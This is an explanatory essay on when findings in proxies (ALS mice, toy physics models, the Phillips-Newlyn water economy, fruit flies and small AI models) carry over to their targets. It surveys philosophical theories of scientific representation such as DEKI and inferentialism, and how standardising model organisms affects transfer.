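# From Proxy to Target: When Findings in Animal Models, Toy Models and Small AI Systems Carry Over

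## Proxies, targets and the question of transfer

Scientists often study one system to learn about another. They give a drug to mice to find out what it might do for patients, or tow a model ship through a tank to work out how powerful an engine the real ship needs. The system they study is the *proxy* (also called a "surrogate" or "model"), and the system or class of systems they want to make a claim about is the *target*. In most such work, a finding about the proxy is useful only if it carries over to the target, and sometimes it does not.

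### A drug that helped mice

Minocycline is an antibiotic with a long safety record. In *Minocycline inhibits cytochrome c release and delays progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Zhu, Stavrovskaya and colleagues (2002) reported that it helped mice with a form of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS destroys the nerve cells that control movement and kills most patients within three to five years of their first symptoms. The mice carried a mutated human gene, SOD1, which causes the disease in some families. The team injected ten of the mice with the drug daily from the age of five weeks, and gave ten others salt water. Movement problems began at 109 days on average in the treated mice and at 90 days in the others. Average survival rose from 125.6 to 136.8 days. One of the co-authors repeated the test with eight mice per group and a slightly higher dose, and got similar results.

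Robert Friedlander, who led the study, thought minocycline was a good candidate for human trials because it was safe, reached the brain and worked when swallowed, according to a release from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS, 2002), which helped fund the study. In the trial that followed, 412 patients took either minocycline or a placebo for nine months. NINDS later added to its release that patients on minocycline had declined 25 percent faster than those on the placebo, on a standard scale of everyday function.

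Suppose a reader of the 2002 release had concluded that minocycline would slow ALS in people, which neither the team nor the institute claimed. The reader would have gone from a finding about the proxy, that the drug lengthened the lives of these mice, to a conclusion about the target, people with ALS. That inference assumes that patients respond, in this respect, as the mice did. The mouse data alone cannot establish that assumption, because they include no patients.

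The original finding that minocycline helped mice may have been wrong, so the step from mice to patients may not explain what happened. *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model* (2008) used records of 5,429 mice of the same type to identify which nuisance factors distort survival results. It then reports retests of minocycline and seven other compounds under a stricter design, with the doses and routes from the earlier reports. None of the eight lengthened survival, and the paper concludes that most of the published benefits were probably noise. One of the eight was riluzole, at that time the only drug with a proven benefit in ALS patients, whose lives it extends by about three months. A reader who trusted the stricter mouse experiments would therefore have been right to doubt minocycline, but would also have dismissed a drug that works. That reader also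 could not have predicted from the lack of effect in mice that minocycline would make patients worse.

The mice also differed from most patients in the cause of their disease and the timing of their treatment. About 20 percent of patients with the inherited form of ALS have SOD1 mutations, and the inherited form makes up less than a tenth of all cases, so fewer than one patient in fifty shares the mice's genetic fault. The mice began treatment about eight weeks before untreated mice showed symptoms, whereas the patients in the trial were already ill. *Tetracyclines and Neuromuscular Disorders* reports a later experiment in which minocycline protected mice when treatment began before symptoms but worsened inflammation in the nervous system when it began after onset. On that evidence, the original finding might not have carried over even to mice of the same strain that were a few weeks older.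 The results for one drug do not show how often findings in mice hold in people.

### The terms

*Surrogate reasoning* is reasoning about a proxy to reach claims about its target. The philosopher Chris Swoyer called it "surrogative reasoning" in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) treats it as something any theory of scientific models must account for. Models allow this kind of reasoning, while names, which also stand for things, do not. People can learn about a palace from a cardboard model of it, but not about atoms by examining the word "atom".

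*Extrapolation* is a narrower term for inferring that a relation found in one population or system holds in a different one. (It can also mean continuing a trend beyond the existing data.) Khosrowi, in *What's successful extrapolation*, concentrates on causal effects, which economists and policy analysts measure in a study population and then want to carry over to a distinct target population. The inference from mice to patients fits this description, since it concerns the same relation in both, that the drug slows the disease. The towing tank fits less well, because the resistance an engineer measures on a small hull differs from the resistance the full-sized ship will meet, and the engineer has to convert the one into the other before making any claim about the ship.

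Two further terms, *internal validity* and *external validity*, come from the methodology of experiments. Internal validity is the degree to which a study rules out explanations of its result other than the one under test. External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the study's conditions. Campbell and Stanley (1966) surveyed research designs and listed the factors that threaten each kind of validity. The retest of minocycline in mice cast doubt on the internal validity of the earlier work, while the experiment on timing concerned its external validity.

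Good internal validity does not guarantee external validity, and rapamycin is a current example. Doctors prescribe the drug to transplant patients to suppress the immune system. In a 2009 study by a US government testing programme, it extended the lives of genetically varied mice, even though they first received it at 20 months, an advanced age for a mouse. Many more studies of mouse lifespan followed, including independent ones by at least twelve other groups, and *Bench to bedside* (2026) rates rapamycin the most reproducible compound of its kind. Some healthy adults already seek out the drug because of the animal results, but *What is the clinical evidence to support off-label rapamycin therapy* (2025) holds that nobody has established a benefit of low doses in such people. They have made the same inference from mice to humans as the imagined reader of the 2002 release. They may turn out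 to be right, but further mouse studies of the same kind will not show whether the drug benefits healthy humans.

### Why researchers use proxies

Researchers often cannot study the target directly. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book on extrapolation, Trott mentions ethics and feasibility as the usual obstacles. One of Steel's examples is whether a substance causes cancer in humans. Toxicologists feed it to rats because they are not allowed to test it by feeding it to people.

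Proxies also save time and money. An untreated ALS mouse lives for about four months, so a survival experiment is over within half a year. Researchers can also use proxies to study things that are hard to reach in the target. Zhu and colleagues examined the spinal cords of their mice during the disease, which no one could do with living patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) recounts that the physiologists August Krogh and Christian Bohr used the tortoise to study breathing because its windpipe branches high in the neck, which made it easier to examine each lung separately.

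Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), imagine a shipbuilder who must fit an old liner, the SS Monterey, with a new engine that will drive it at a given speed under a given load. Fitting the wrong engine could be an expensive mistake, so the shipbuilder tests a scale model first. A shipbuilder designing a new ship can only test a model, because the target does not exist yet.

Almost all of these reasons concern convenience, which is no evidence that a finding will carry over. The encyclopedia's entry on model organisms reproduces a list of twenty criteria by which biologists choose a species, including ease of supply, cost, training requirements and community support. By a strict count, only two of the twenty, "comparative potential" and "translational potential", bear directly on whether the results will apply to another species. Some conveniences can even make a finding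 less likely to carry over. Breeders remove natural variation from laboratory strains so that an intervention has the same effect each time and other laboratories can repeat the experiment, but a highly uniform strain may represent a varied target less well. Researchers have therefore begun to restore some variation, for instance by exposing laboratory mice to microbes again.

### Animals, toy models and small AI models

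Most of the cases below come from three families of proxy. The first is the *model organism*, a standardised species that biologists study in order to learn about others. The US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list in 2000 that included the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, a roundworm and a yeast. The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes animals that substitute for one particular target from animals that exemplify a whole lineage, as the zebrafish does for vertebrate embryos. A substitute, such as the ALS mice, has to respond to an intervention as its target would.

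A *toy model* is a very simple, highly idealised model that is still meant to tell us about something real. It usually consists of an imagined situation and some equations. Nguyen and Frigg describe a model of this sort for a film stunt in which a car must jump the gap in a half-open drawbridge. The planner imagines a perfect sphere rolling up one of two facing slopes in a vacuum, with gravity as the only force acting on it. Let the bridge have length l when closed, and let each half rise to an angle α. The gap between the two tips is then l(1 − cos α). A projectile that leaves the slope at speed v comes back to the same height after a horizontal distance of v² sin 2α / g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two distances equal gives the lowest speed that clears the gap:

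v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

For a 60-metre bridge with its halves raised to 30 degrees, the gap is about 8 metres and the speed needed to clear it is about 34 kilometres an hour. That speed is calculated for the sphere. The stunt driver will be driving a car through air, and still needs a reason to think that the same speed applies.

A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what it produces. Small models have millions of them, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it behaves.

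Researchers study small language models to learn about large ones for the same reasons shipbuilders test scale models: the large version is expensive to build and may not exist yet. They also fine-tune models to have a particular fault so that they can study it under controlled conditions, and they call the result an AI model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In both cases, the proxy and the target are AI systems. The encyclopedia's entry discusses a different practice, in which artificial agents stand in for animals or people in tests of navigation or problem-solving in virtual environments. Critics of that practice point out that the programs share no evolutionary history with any animal, so it is unclear which creatures the results apply to. Small and large language models have more in common, often including the same basic design and similar training text, but for some questions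 the difference in size may be what matters.

The word "model" can mislead here, because an AI model is a trained program and need not be a model *of* anything. It becomes a proxy when someone studies it to learn about another system.

### Being about the target and being right about it

That raises the question of what makes a proxy about its target, and so why the mice in Boston had a bearing on people with ALS when the mice in the hospital's walls did not. A separate question is what would have justified anyone, before the trial, in believing what the Boston mice suggested about patients. Nguyen and Frigg, whose theory of representation is called DEKI, draw a closely related distinction. Their "Semantic Question" is what makes a model represent its target, and their "Accuracy Question" is what makes that representation accurate.

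The accuracy of a claim about the target depends on what the target is like, while its credibility depends on people's reasons for believing it, usually before they can check. A claim can have either without the other. The trial settled that minocycline does not slow ALS at the doses it used. In 2002 the question was how much confidence the mouse results justified, and anyone who relies on a proxy faces the same kind of question.

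The two questions need separate answers because a proxy can be about its target and still be wrong. Suppose the stunt planner misread the drawings and the halves of the bridge actually stand at 60 degrees. The car then needs to travel at about 66 kilometres an hour, but the model gives 34, and the driver ends up in the river. The error was dangerous because the model was about that bridge. Nguyen and Frigg also imagine a shipbuilder with no plans who uses an empty barrel as a model of the ship. The barrel still represents the ship, although it does so badly.

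They require any theory of how models represent to allow for misrepresentation and to distinguish it from a failure to represent at all. Otherwise, no model could misrepresent its target. If the mice had represented ALS patients only on the condition that they did so accurately, the trial would have shown that they had never represented patients, and there would be no false claim to explain. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom gets the distribution of electric charge wrong, but it is still a model of the atom.

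A proxy can also be wrong on one point and right on another. Ptolemy's model of the heavens puts the Earth at the centre, yet it gives the positions of the planets in the night sky accurately enough for navigators. The research on ALS mice also involved more than one claim. Zhu and colleagues argued that minocycline protects cells by stopping mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, from releasing a protein called cytochrome c. They tested this in isolated mitochondria, cultured cells and mice. The trial measured how fast patients declined but did not test that mechanism.

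## What makes one system represent another

A proxy can represent its target inaccurately, so accuracy cannot be what makes it a representation. Philosophers have instead proposed the user's say-so, similarity, shared structure and the inferences people draw. Nguyen and Frigg set several conditions for a theory of representation, and two matter most for comparing the answers below. The theory should explain how people can learn about the target by studying the proxy, and it should allow for misrepresentation. Most of the objections to the first four answers come from Nguyen and Frigg's review, and they have their own theory to defend.

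Phillips and Newlyn built a system of tanks and pipes to model a national economy, with water standing for money. Their machine is a useful test of the idea that one system models another because the two are alike. That idea is much more plausible for mice and patients, which are both mammals, than for a water tank and a treasury.

### Stipulation

The simplest answer is that a model represents whatever its user decides it represents. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen defended this view in 2006. They hold that only mental representation, the way thoughts are about things, needs a deep explanation, and that every other kind derives from it. On their view, a diner can make a salt shaker represent Madagascar just by saying so, and a scientist's model gets its target in the same way.

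Declaring that a salt shaker represents Madagascar does not let anyone learn about Madagascar from the shaker. Suppose the shaker sits to the right of a pepper mill that represents Mozambique. A diner might correctly conclude that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, but only by using a further rule, that right on the table means east on the map, which the declaration did not include. Callender and Cohen accept that some representations are more useful than others, but they treat usefulness as a practical matter that has no bearing on whether something represents. Nguyen and Frigg reply that someone still has to explain that usefulness. This seems a fair demand, since people build models to use them.

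Stipulation also explains little about how a representation can be wrong. It correctly lets the shaker represent Madagascar even if it is nothing like the island. But the diner who merely declares that the shaker stands for Madagascar has not ascribed any property to the island, and so cannot have misdescribed it.

### Similarity

Similarity explains learning much better. If a model and its target share properties, then a property found in the model should turn up in the target as well. But simple similarity can't be what makes one thing represent another, because any two things are similar in some respect, so everything would represent everything else. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that similarity also runs in both directions, while representation often doesn't. The model ship and the liner resemble each other, but the liner does not represent the model. Few things represent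 themselves, even though everything resembles itself.

Restricting the theory to relevant similarities helps only with the first problem. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail resembles Churchill in the relevant respects, but the ant has never seen him and has not drawn him. The restricted theory also rules out misrepresentation, because it implies that a model that differs from its target in the relevant respects does not represent it at all.

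Ronald Giere repaired the similarity account by adding the user. A scientist uses a model to represent a target by proposing that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees, for some purpose. If that hypothesis is false, the model misrepresents the target. Representation also has a direction, because the scientist uses the model to represent the target and not the reverse. The model is now about the target because of the scientist's proposal, while the actual similarity, if there is any, makes it accurate. Giere allowed that similarity was probably not the only way in which models represent.

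Resemblance may still be a good measure of accuracy. Michael Weisberg has developed a measure in which the user compares the features of model and target and gives some more weight than others. Wendy Parker objects that the comparison handles identical features better than merely close ones. Scientific models are often only close to their targets, as a red bus and a red phone box may be alike in colour without being the same shade. The water machine raises a broader doubt. Water and money both flow and accumulate, but an economist cannot find out how much money a litre stands for by looking for a resemblance.

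### Shared structure

A related family of theories bases representation on the pattern of relations alone, not on similar properties. These philosophers borrow the term *structure* from mathematics, where it means a set of objects U with a set of relations R defined on them, written ⟨U, R⟩. The objects can be anything, and a relation amounts to a list of which objects stand in it. Two structures are *isomorphic* if their objects can be paired one to one so that a relation holds among objects in the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the second.

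If water can flow from one tank to another in the machine exactly when money can flow between the corresponding sectors of the economy, the two have the same structure in this respect. We can then use the pairing of tanks with sectors to turn any fact about the pattern of flows in the machine into a claim about the economy. This clearly accounts for how we learn about one system from another. If mathematics is the study of structures, it could also explain why mathematics is so useful in science.

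But if the economy has one flow that the machine lacks, the two are not isomorphic, and a theory that equates representation with isomorphism implies that the machine does not represent the economy at all. Weaker mappings relax the requirement; a homomorphism, for example, can map several objects to the same one. Partial isomorphism, which Steven French, Otávio Bueno and others favour, leaves open whether some relations hold, so it can accommodate a flow that the builders left out. It is less clear how partial isomorphism accommodates a distortion, such as treating the Sun as a perfect sphere.

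Isomorphism also does not determine which system a model represents. A pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain kind of electric circuit, but a model of one is not automatically a model of the other. If isomorphism were enough for representation, Bernhard Riemann would have discovered general relativity when he worked out the geometry that Einstein later used.

Nguyen and Frigg add that few structuralists defended the plain version. Bas van Fraassen, one of the best known, holds that nothing represents unless someone uses it to represent. This is the same repair Giere made, and it has the same effect, because isomorphism becomes a standard of accuracy or one style of modelling among others. Structuralists also have a problem of their own, which is that an isomorphism holds between two structures, and an economy is not a set with a list of relations. The theorist can take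 the structure from economic data, but then the model seems to represent the data rather than the economy. The theorist can instead look for a structure in the economy itself, but people can divide the same economy into objects and relations in more than one way.

### Inference

Mauricio Suárez bases his account of representation on how people use models. He argues that A represents B only if A's "representational force" points to B, meaning that A leads competent and informed users to think of B, and A allows them to draw specific inferences about B. He claims only that these conditions are necessary. He also declines on principle to look for anything deeper, by analogy with theories on which truth has no substantial nature.

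Suárez's account easily allows for misrepresentation, because inferences can lead to false conclusions. But it does little to explain how we learn about one system from another. Economists can draw inferences about money from the water machine, and the account appeals to this ability without explaining it. Suárez holds that a general theory should not try to explain it.

Gabriele Contessa saw no reason to start with so modest an aim. In 2007 he proposed that a model represents a target for a user if and only if the user *interprets* the model in terms of the target. The user takes the model to stand for the target, pairs each relevant object in the model with exactly one object in the target, and then pairs their properties and relations. This scheme explains how the user gets from a fact about a tank to a claim about a bank. Its weak point is misrepresentation. Read strictly, it seems to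 require the target to contain every object and property that the user matches to the model, and a bad model may well include things that the target lacks. José Díez has since proposed a version that avoids this problem.

### The DEKI account

Frigg and Nguyen's theory begins from a distinction that Goodman and Catherine Elgin drew for art, between what a picture stands for and what kind of picture it is. Both facts need explaining. A bulldog caricature of Churchill stands for Churchill but is a dog-picture, so it represents him *as* a bulldog. A lightning bolt on a poster might stand for the fastest greyhound at the races without being a dog-picture.

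A scientific model, likewise, represents a target T as a Z, where Z is a kind of thing, such as an economy of a certain sort. The model M consists of an object X, which Sartori calls the *carrier*, and an *interpretation* I, which pairs properties of X with properties of Zs. For quantities, it also pairs their values. Unlike Contessa's interpretation, this one does not mention the target. Nguyen and Frigg then define M = ⟨X, I⟩ as representing T as Z if and only if it meets four conditions:

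1. *Denotation*: M stands for T, as a name stands for its bearer.
2. *Exemplification*: M has certain Z-properties P₁, …, Pₙ under the interpretation, and also refers to them, as a cloth sample does with its colour.
3. *Keying-up*: M comes with a key K, a rule that associates the set of properties P₁, …, Pₙ with a set Q₁, …, Qₘ, which may be the same set.
4. *Imputation*: M ascribes at least one of the properties Q₁, …, Qₘ to T.

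In practice people do the ascribing, by means of the model. The initials of the four conditions give the theory its name.

In the Phillips-Newlyn machine, the carrier is the apparatus of tanks, pipes and water. The interpretation turns it into a model economy by treating water as money, tanks as places where money accumulates, and a litre as a fixed sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that a litre stands for £10 million. An economist opens a valve that stands for government spending, and over the next two minutes one tank gains three litres of water. Under the interpretation, the balance in the corresponding part of the model economy has risen by £30 million.

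So far the economist has learned only about an imaginary economy. If the machine denotes the British economy, she can also use it to make claims about Britain. The machine exemplifies the rise in the balance but not the colour of its pipes. The key then adjusts the exemplified properties where necessary. *Representation and Artefactualism* (Sartori, 2026) gives the machine's timescale as an example, since a brief cycle in the tanks corresponds to a long period in a real economy. If one minute corresponds to a year and the key leaves the sums of money unchanged, the economist imputes the rise to Britain by claiming that the corresponding balance there would rise by £30 million over two years.

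The theory passes both tests. The interpretation and the key explain how someone can get from the level of a tank to a claim about a country, and the four conditions don't require that claim to be true. If the British balance would in fact fall, the machine has misrepresented Britain. The theory also explains why the machine is a model of an economy even when students run it with no country in mind.

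This standard is easy to meet, though. The diner who adds a rule about left and right to the salt shaker appears to satisfy all four conditions, at least for the one claim about Madagascar and Mozambique. Frigg and Nguyen could accept this, because on their view it is easy to make one thing represent another but hard to do it well. But then calling something a representation, in their sense, gives no reason to believe what anyone concludes from it. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have criticised the theory on closely related grounds, arguing that it provides no way to distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones.

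### Can a theory do without denotation?

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) offer an alternative in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*. They include justification in the definition itself, so that M is a scientific representation of T if and only if M has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about T. They do not use similarity, shared structure or denotation to explain what justifies an inference. Like Suárez, they put inference first, but they describe in detail how scientists become entitled to an inference.

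Their main example is the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey. Its equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

and for most starting values x and y rise and fall in offset cycles. If x = γ/δ and y = α/β, however, both stay constant. Treated as pure mathematics, this has no bearing on animals. To conclude that real populations can be stable, ecologists need a good reason to read x as the number of prey, y as the number of predators and α as the rate at which the prey multiply. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord call this *characterisation*. The reading is open to challenge, because αx implies that prey without predators would multiply for ever. Whether that matters depends on the question, so the model also needs *relevance*. Some questions require *measurement*. Ecologists who applied the model to lynx in nineteenth-century Canada had to estimate its values from the Hudson's Bay Company's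 records of the fur trade. The conclusion must then follow from the model (*derivation*), and there must be no known fact that refutes or undermines it (*no defeaters*).

On this view, someone who calls the equations a representation of the Canadian lynx is endorsing a set of inferences. Similarly, according to the philosopher Robert Brandom, a person who replies "that's true" is endorsing what the other person said, not reporting a further relation between the words and the world. Misrepresentation is then a matter of degree, because a poor model yields few true conclusions of interest. The equations sometimes fit the Canadian data so badly that ecologists joked about rabbits eating lynx. A model that supports no justified inferences relevant to the inquiry does not represent at all.

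Khalifa, Millson and Risjord anticipate the objection that their account relies on denotation after all, since someone who reads x as "the rabbit population" seems to have made x stand for rabbits. They reply that this reading only links x to words. How words refer is a problem for the philosophy of language, and every theory of scientific models takes it for granted.

Sartori argues in *Smugglers of reference* that the reply does not work. The prey in the equations come in fractional numbers, are all alike and die only when a predator eats them, so linking x to the words "prey population" gives us an imaginary population. Something else has to connect it to real animals, such as the Adriatic fish that Vito Volterra wanted to understand. The other entitlements cannot supply that connection either. We cannot ask whether the model is relevant, or what would count against it, until we know which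 animals it is meant to be about. We also cannot call it idealised, because a model is idealised only in comparison with some target.

This is his best argument, because it is hard to see how scientists could assess an inference about the Adriatic without first taking the model to be about the Adriatic. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord do say that the conclusions are about the target because scientists describe it while they build and work with the model, so the disagreement is partly over whether to call the result denotation. Sartori requires very little for denotation, since it can arise by simple decision and scientists need not be aware of it. He also grants that a model may come to denote a target because earlier inferences about that target succeeded.

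His other arguments vary more in strength. He points to the steady-state model of the universe, which cosmologists proposed in 1948 as an alternative to the Big Bang. They developed it for almost twenty years without knowing whether its predictions were right, and it ruled out the background radiation that astronomers detected in 1964. It was still a model of the universe throughout. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord might answer that they require only *some* justified inferences, and that the model may have supported a few. The shipbuilder's barrel is a harder case for them. If no justified conclusion about the liner follows from the barrel, they have to deny that the barrel represents the liner, whereas Nguyen and Frigg count it as a bad representation.

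Sartori also argues that the definition is too broad. The syllogism about Socrates being mortal seems to meet all five requirements, yet it is not a model of Socrates. We can also make justified inferences about a hand from the hammer it holds, and about Volterra's mathematical abilities from the Lotka-Volterra equations, so the definition would count the hammer as representing the hand and the equations as representing Volterra. The syllogism is harder for Khalifa, Millson and Risjord to exclude than the Volterra example. They may be able to exclude the latter because they are concerned with inferences that start from a result derived *within* the model, and Volterra's skill is not such a result.

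### Models as tools

Another group of philosophers, the *artefactualists*, doubt that an account of models should start with representation. They include Tarja Knuuttila, Adrian Currie and Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira. They see a model first as an artefact that people build, handle and use for a purpose, and they think its material matters. Sartori finds two serious objections in their work.

Scientists use many models without using them to represent anything. Physicists work with very simple models as a first step towards better ones, and engineers design bridges that do not exist. Biologists may use fruit flies to develop a technique they will later use on mice. Similarly, learning to hammer nails into a table helps with making chairs, even though the table does not represent a chair.

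Sartori accepts most of this. He keeps interpretation and exemplification as the features that make something a model, but holds that denotation and imputation are present only when the model represents something. The physicist's first attempt is thus a model, though it does not represent any real system. He counts measuring instruments as representations but not as models. For example, scientists use water fleas, which react to poisons, to detect toxicity in water. With a suitable key, the fleas' condition represents the toxicity, even though the fleas do not resemble it.

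A case from economics falls in between. In 1970 James Tobin built a model on what Knuuttila calls ultra-Keynesian assumptions, and it produced the same cycles of monetary policy and inflation that Milton Friedman explained differently. Knuuttila reads the model as a demonstration of what is possible, with no obvious real target. Sartori replies that a key can turn the result into the claim that real economies *could* work like this. That claim is weak, but it shows that the cycles alone do not establish Friedman's explanation.

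The other objection is that representation explains nothing about why models succeed. Sanches de Oliveira argues that if a model can represent its target and still be badly wrong, representing the target cannot be what makes it informative. Sartori concedes that representation does not guarantee success, but he replies that the DEKI conditions let us identify what contributed to a success: people interpreted the model well, it made the right properties stand out, and they had a suitable key. This seems right, but it supports a good part of the artefactualists' view, because the success is explained by how well people carried out each step, and the bare fact of representation adds little to that explanation.

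### What the dispute changes for a reader

Someone who only wants to know whether a finding transfers doesn't need to settle most of these questions. Whether minocycline would help patients did not depend on which theory of representation is correct. In DEKI's terms, the mice represented patients as soon as researchers used them to ascribe a benefit to patients, and the trial showed that the ascription was false. In the terms of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, the trial supplied a defeater by refuting the conclusion about patients. The 2008 retests challenged an earlier step, the derivation, by casting doubt on the mouse result from which any inference to patients would have started.

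The dispute affects how a reader should understand the phrase "this is a model of ALS". For Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, the phrase implies that some inferences from the mice to patients are already justified, and the speaker should be able to say which ones and why. For Frigg and Nguyen, it doesn't imply that any are justified. A reader who assumes the stronger meaning when a researcher intends the weaker one will trust the finding too much.

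Frigg and Nguyen distinguish two ways a conclusion can be correct, and Sartori uses this distinction in his reply. A conclusion has *derivational correctness* if it follows from the model by the representation's own rules, and *factual correctness* if it is true of the target. The economist with the water machine can check derivational correctness by going over her readings and her key. To check factual correctness, she needs evidence from outside the machine, such as data on the British economy or the results of other models. On Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's account, she also needs outside evidence, because she cannot rule out defeaters by looking at the tanks.

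The artefactualists would have us ask, before either check, whether the researchers were making a claim about the target at all. Work that perfects a way of altering genes in flies can be useful even if the flies don't represent mice. But as Sartori points out, a biologist who wants to use the method on mice still has to assume that the two species are alike in the ways the method depends on.

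## Which properties a proxy can show

The economist with the water machine reads the water level in a tank and ignores the colour of the pipes. The second DEKI condition, exemplification, covers this selection. Goodman and Elgin developed the idea mainly for art, and Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific Representation Is Representation-As*, adapt it to scientific models. Exemplification matters for transfer because researchers have to see a property in the proxy before they can ask whether the target has it too. Much laboratory work goes into making a single property visible.

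### Having a property and showing it

Customers use the swatches in a tailor's sample book to learn about the pattern and colour of the cloth. Each swatch also has a size, a weight and an age, but customers don't expect the finished suit to share these. Goodman's formula for this is "possession plus reference", meaning that the swatch has the colour and also refers to it. Elgin describes a chip of paint that is blue, rectangular, half an inch long and made in Baltimore on a Tuesday. On the usual reading, the chip is a sample only of blue.

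Frigg and Nguyen define the idea more strictly. An object X exemplifies a property P if and only if X has P and thereby refers to P, in a way that makes P stand out and lets people learn about it. X must have P, so nobody can make a green chip exemplify blue just by saying so, although a diner can make a salt shaker stand for Madagascar that way. X must also refer to P, so displaying P vividly is not enough. Paint spilled on a carpet makes its thickness obvious, but it exemplifies nothing because nobody is using it as a sample. Finally, people must be able to learn about P from X, so a torch beam does not exemplify the speed of light. It travels at that speed, but an onlooker cannot tell from it what the speed is.

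What an object exemplifies depends partly on how people use it. An ordinary front door comes to exemplify its color when someone points to it to show painters which shade to use on the other doors.

X can exemplify P only if X has P, and this affects how we should describe the ALS mice. The treated and untreated groups exemplified a difference in survival, but that did not show what caused the difference. If minocycline had no effect, as the 2008 retests suggest, the mice could not have exemplified an effect of the drug.

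### Flies in bottles and flies in kitchens

Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes in a pair can exchange stretches of DNA, a process called *crossover*. *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, by the philosophers Levy and Currie, describes how Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University studied heredity in fruit flies in the early twentieth century. The group applied its findings to moths, pigeons, cats, silkworms, rabbits and several plants.

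Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, uses this case to separate having a property from exemplifying it. Crossover happens in both kitchen and laboratory flies, but he holds that the kitchen flies exemplify nothing, while the laboratory flies exemplify crossover because scientists modify and control them and interpret them in genetic terms. He also mentions the giant chromosomes in the larvae's salivary glands, which make the mechanism easier to study.

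A breeding test shows what the controls contribute. Suppose two mutations lie on the same chromosome. One changes body colour and the other changes wing shape, and each shows only in flies that inherit it from both parents. A female carries both mutations on one chromosome of the pair and neither on the other. Her mate carries both mutations on both chromosomes, so any difference among their offspring in these two traits comes from the egg. Without crossover, every offspring would show both mutations or neither. If 170 of 1,000 offspring (an invented figure) show only one, 17 percent of the eggs carried a chromosome that had exchanged DNA between the two genes.

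A fly found in a kitchen might have odd wings and a normal body because of crossover, but it is no evidence of crossover because nobody knows its parents. To show crossover, an experimenter needs strains with known mutations, control over which flies mate, and enough offspring to count.

According to Levy and Currie, biologists discovered the fly's giant chromosomes only after the fly had become important. Much of the early work must therefore have relied on crossing experiments. The discovery gave researchers another way to study the fly's chromosomes.

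### What standardisation adds and removes

Morgan and his students first collected flies from places such as window sills. Within a few years they were breeding most of their flies in the laboratory, and researchers eventually altered the strains to make them hardier, simpler to cross and easier to score. *Model Organisms* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2020) describes similar work on other species. Researchers grow thale cress, a small weed, under the same conditions and keep the strains apart to prevent cross-breeding. They may also discard plants with unexpected leaf shapes, in case these carry new mutations. The rat was standardised early, at the Wistar Institute in 1906, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

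Small effects are easier to detect when the subjects are alike. Untreated ALS mice develop movement problems at roughly the same age, so a delay of a few weeks can stand out even in small groups. People develop ALS at such different ages that nobody could detect a delay that short by comparing ten patients with ten others. Even the mice apparently varied enough to mislead researchers.

According to Ankeny and Leonelli, controlled surroundings contribute most to this uniformity. Laboratories fix the light, food and temperature, and they prevent most of the organism's interactions with other species, including microbes. Ankeny and Leonelli call the result "placelessness", because researchers can move work on such an organism from one laboratory to another and expect the same conditions. Biologists often call the standard strain "wild type", even though they produced it in a laboratory and it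 may no longer look or behave much like its wild relatives. An effect that depends on weather, infection or a varied diet will not appear in an animal that never encounters them.

The choice of species can cause a similar problem, because no amount of laboratory skill can make an animal exemplify a feature it doesn't have. Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff argued in 1997 that biologists pick species partly because they are easy to experiment on, and that such species tend to lack some common features of living things, such as complex life cycles and certain kinds of plasticity, the capacity to develop differently in different conditions.

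Visibility and typicality don't always conflict, though. Standardised flies were a good guide to the basic mechanisms of heredity in many species. The risk of being misled is greatest for properties that vary with what researchers have fixed, such as genes, food or age at treatment. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing strains. Much fruit fly research uses Canton-S and Oregon-R alongside other strains, and thale cress researchers compare at least three. A finding that holds in every strain doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one, but it may still depend on the laboratory conditions they all share.

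### Scope and target

People who call the mouse "a good model" may mean that its results apply to many species or that it is useful for studying many things. Ankeny and Leonelli separate these. *Representational scope* is how wide a group of organisms the results extend to. *Representational target* is the range of phenomena, such as metabolism or ageing, that researchers use the organism to explore. (This is not the usual sense of "target", the one paired with "proxy".)

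Red-eared terrapins are a narrow proxy, both in the properties they are used to study and in the species the results apply to. Biologists use them to study how turtles grow their shells. Dogs are difficult subjects for genetics because they breed slowly and have large genomes, but they are valuable for research on behaviour and disease. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a wide proxy in both respects. Researchers use it to study genes, development and physiology, and they often extend the results to humans. For example, they identified key genes for programmed cell death, the regulated process by which a body disposes of its own cells, in the worm and later found corresponding genes in humans.

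Ankeny and Leonelli define a model organism as one to which researchers attribute both a wide scope and a wide target. They use the word "attribute" because biologists assumed a wide scope before anyone had the detailed gene sequences that could test the assumption. Many genes in the worm and the fly have since turned out to differ considerably from their counterparts in mammals. The assumption held up for cell death, but biologists confirmed this by looking for the genes in other species. Levy and Currie point out that when researchers check the target species directly in this way, they are using the model organism as a guide to what to look for, and no longer as grounds for a conclusion.

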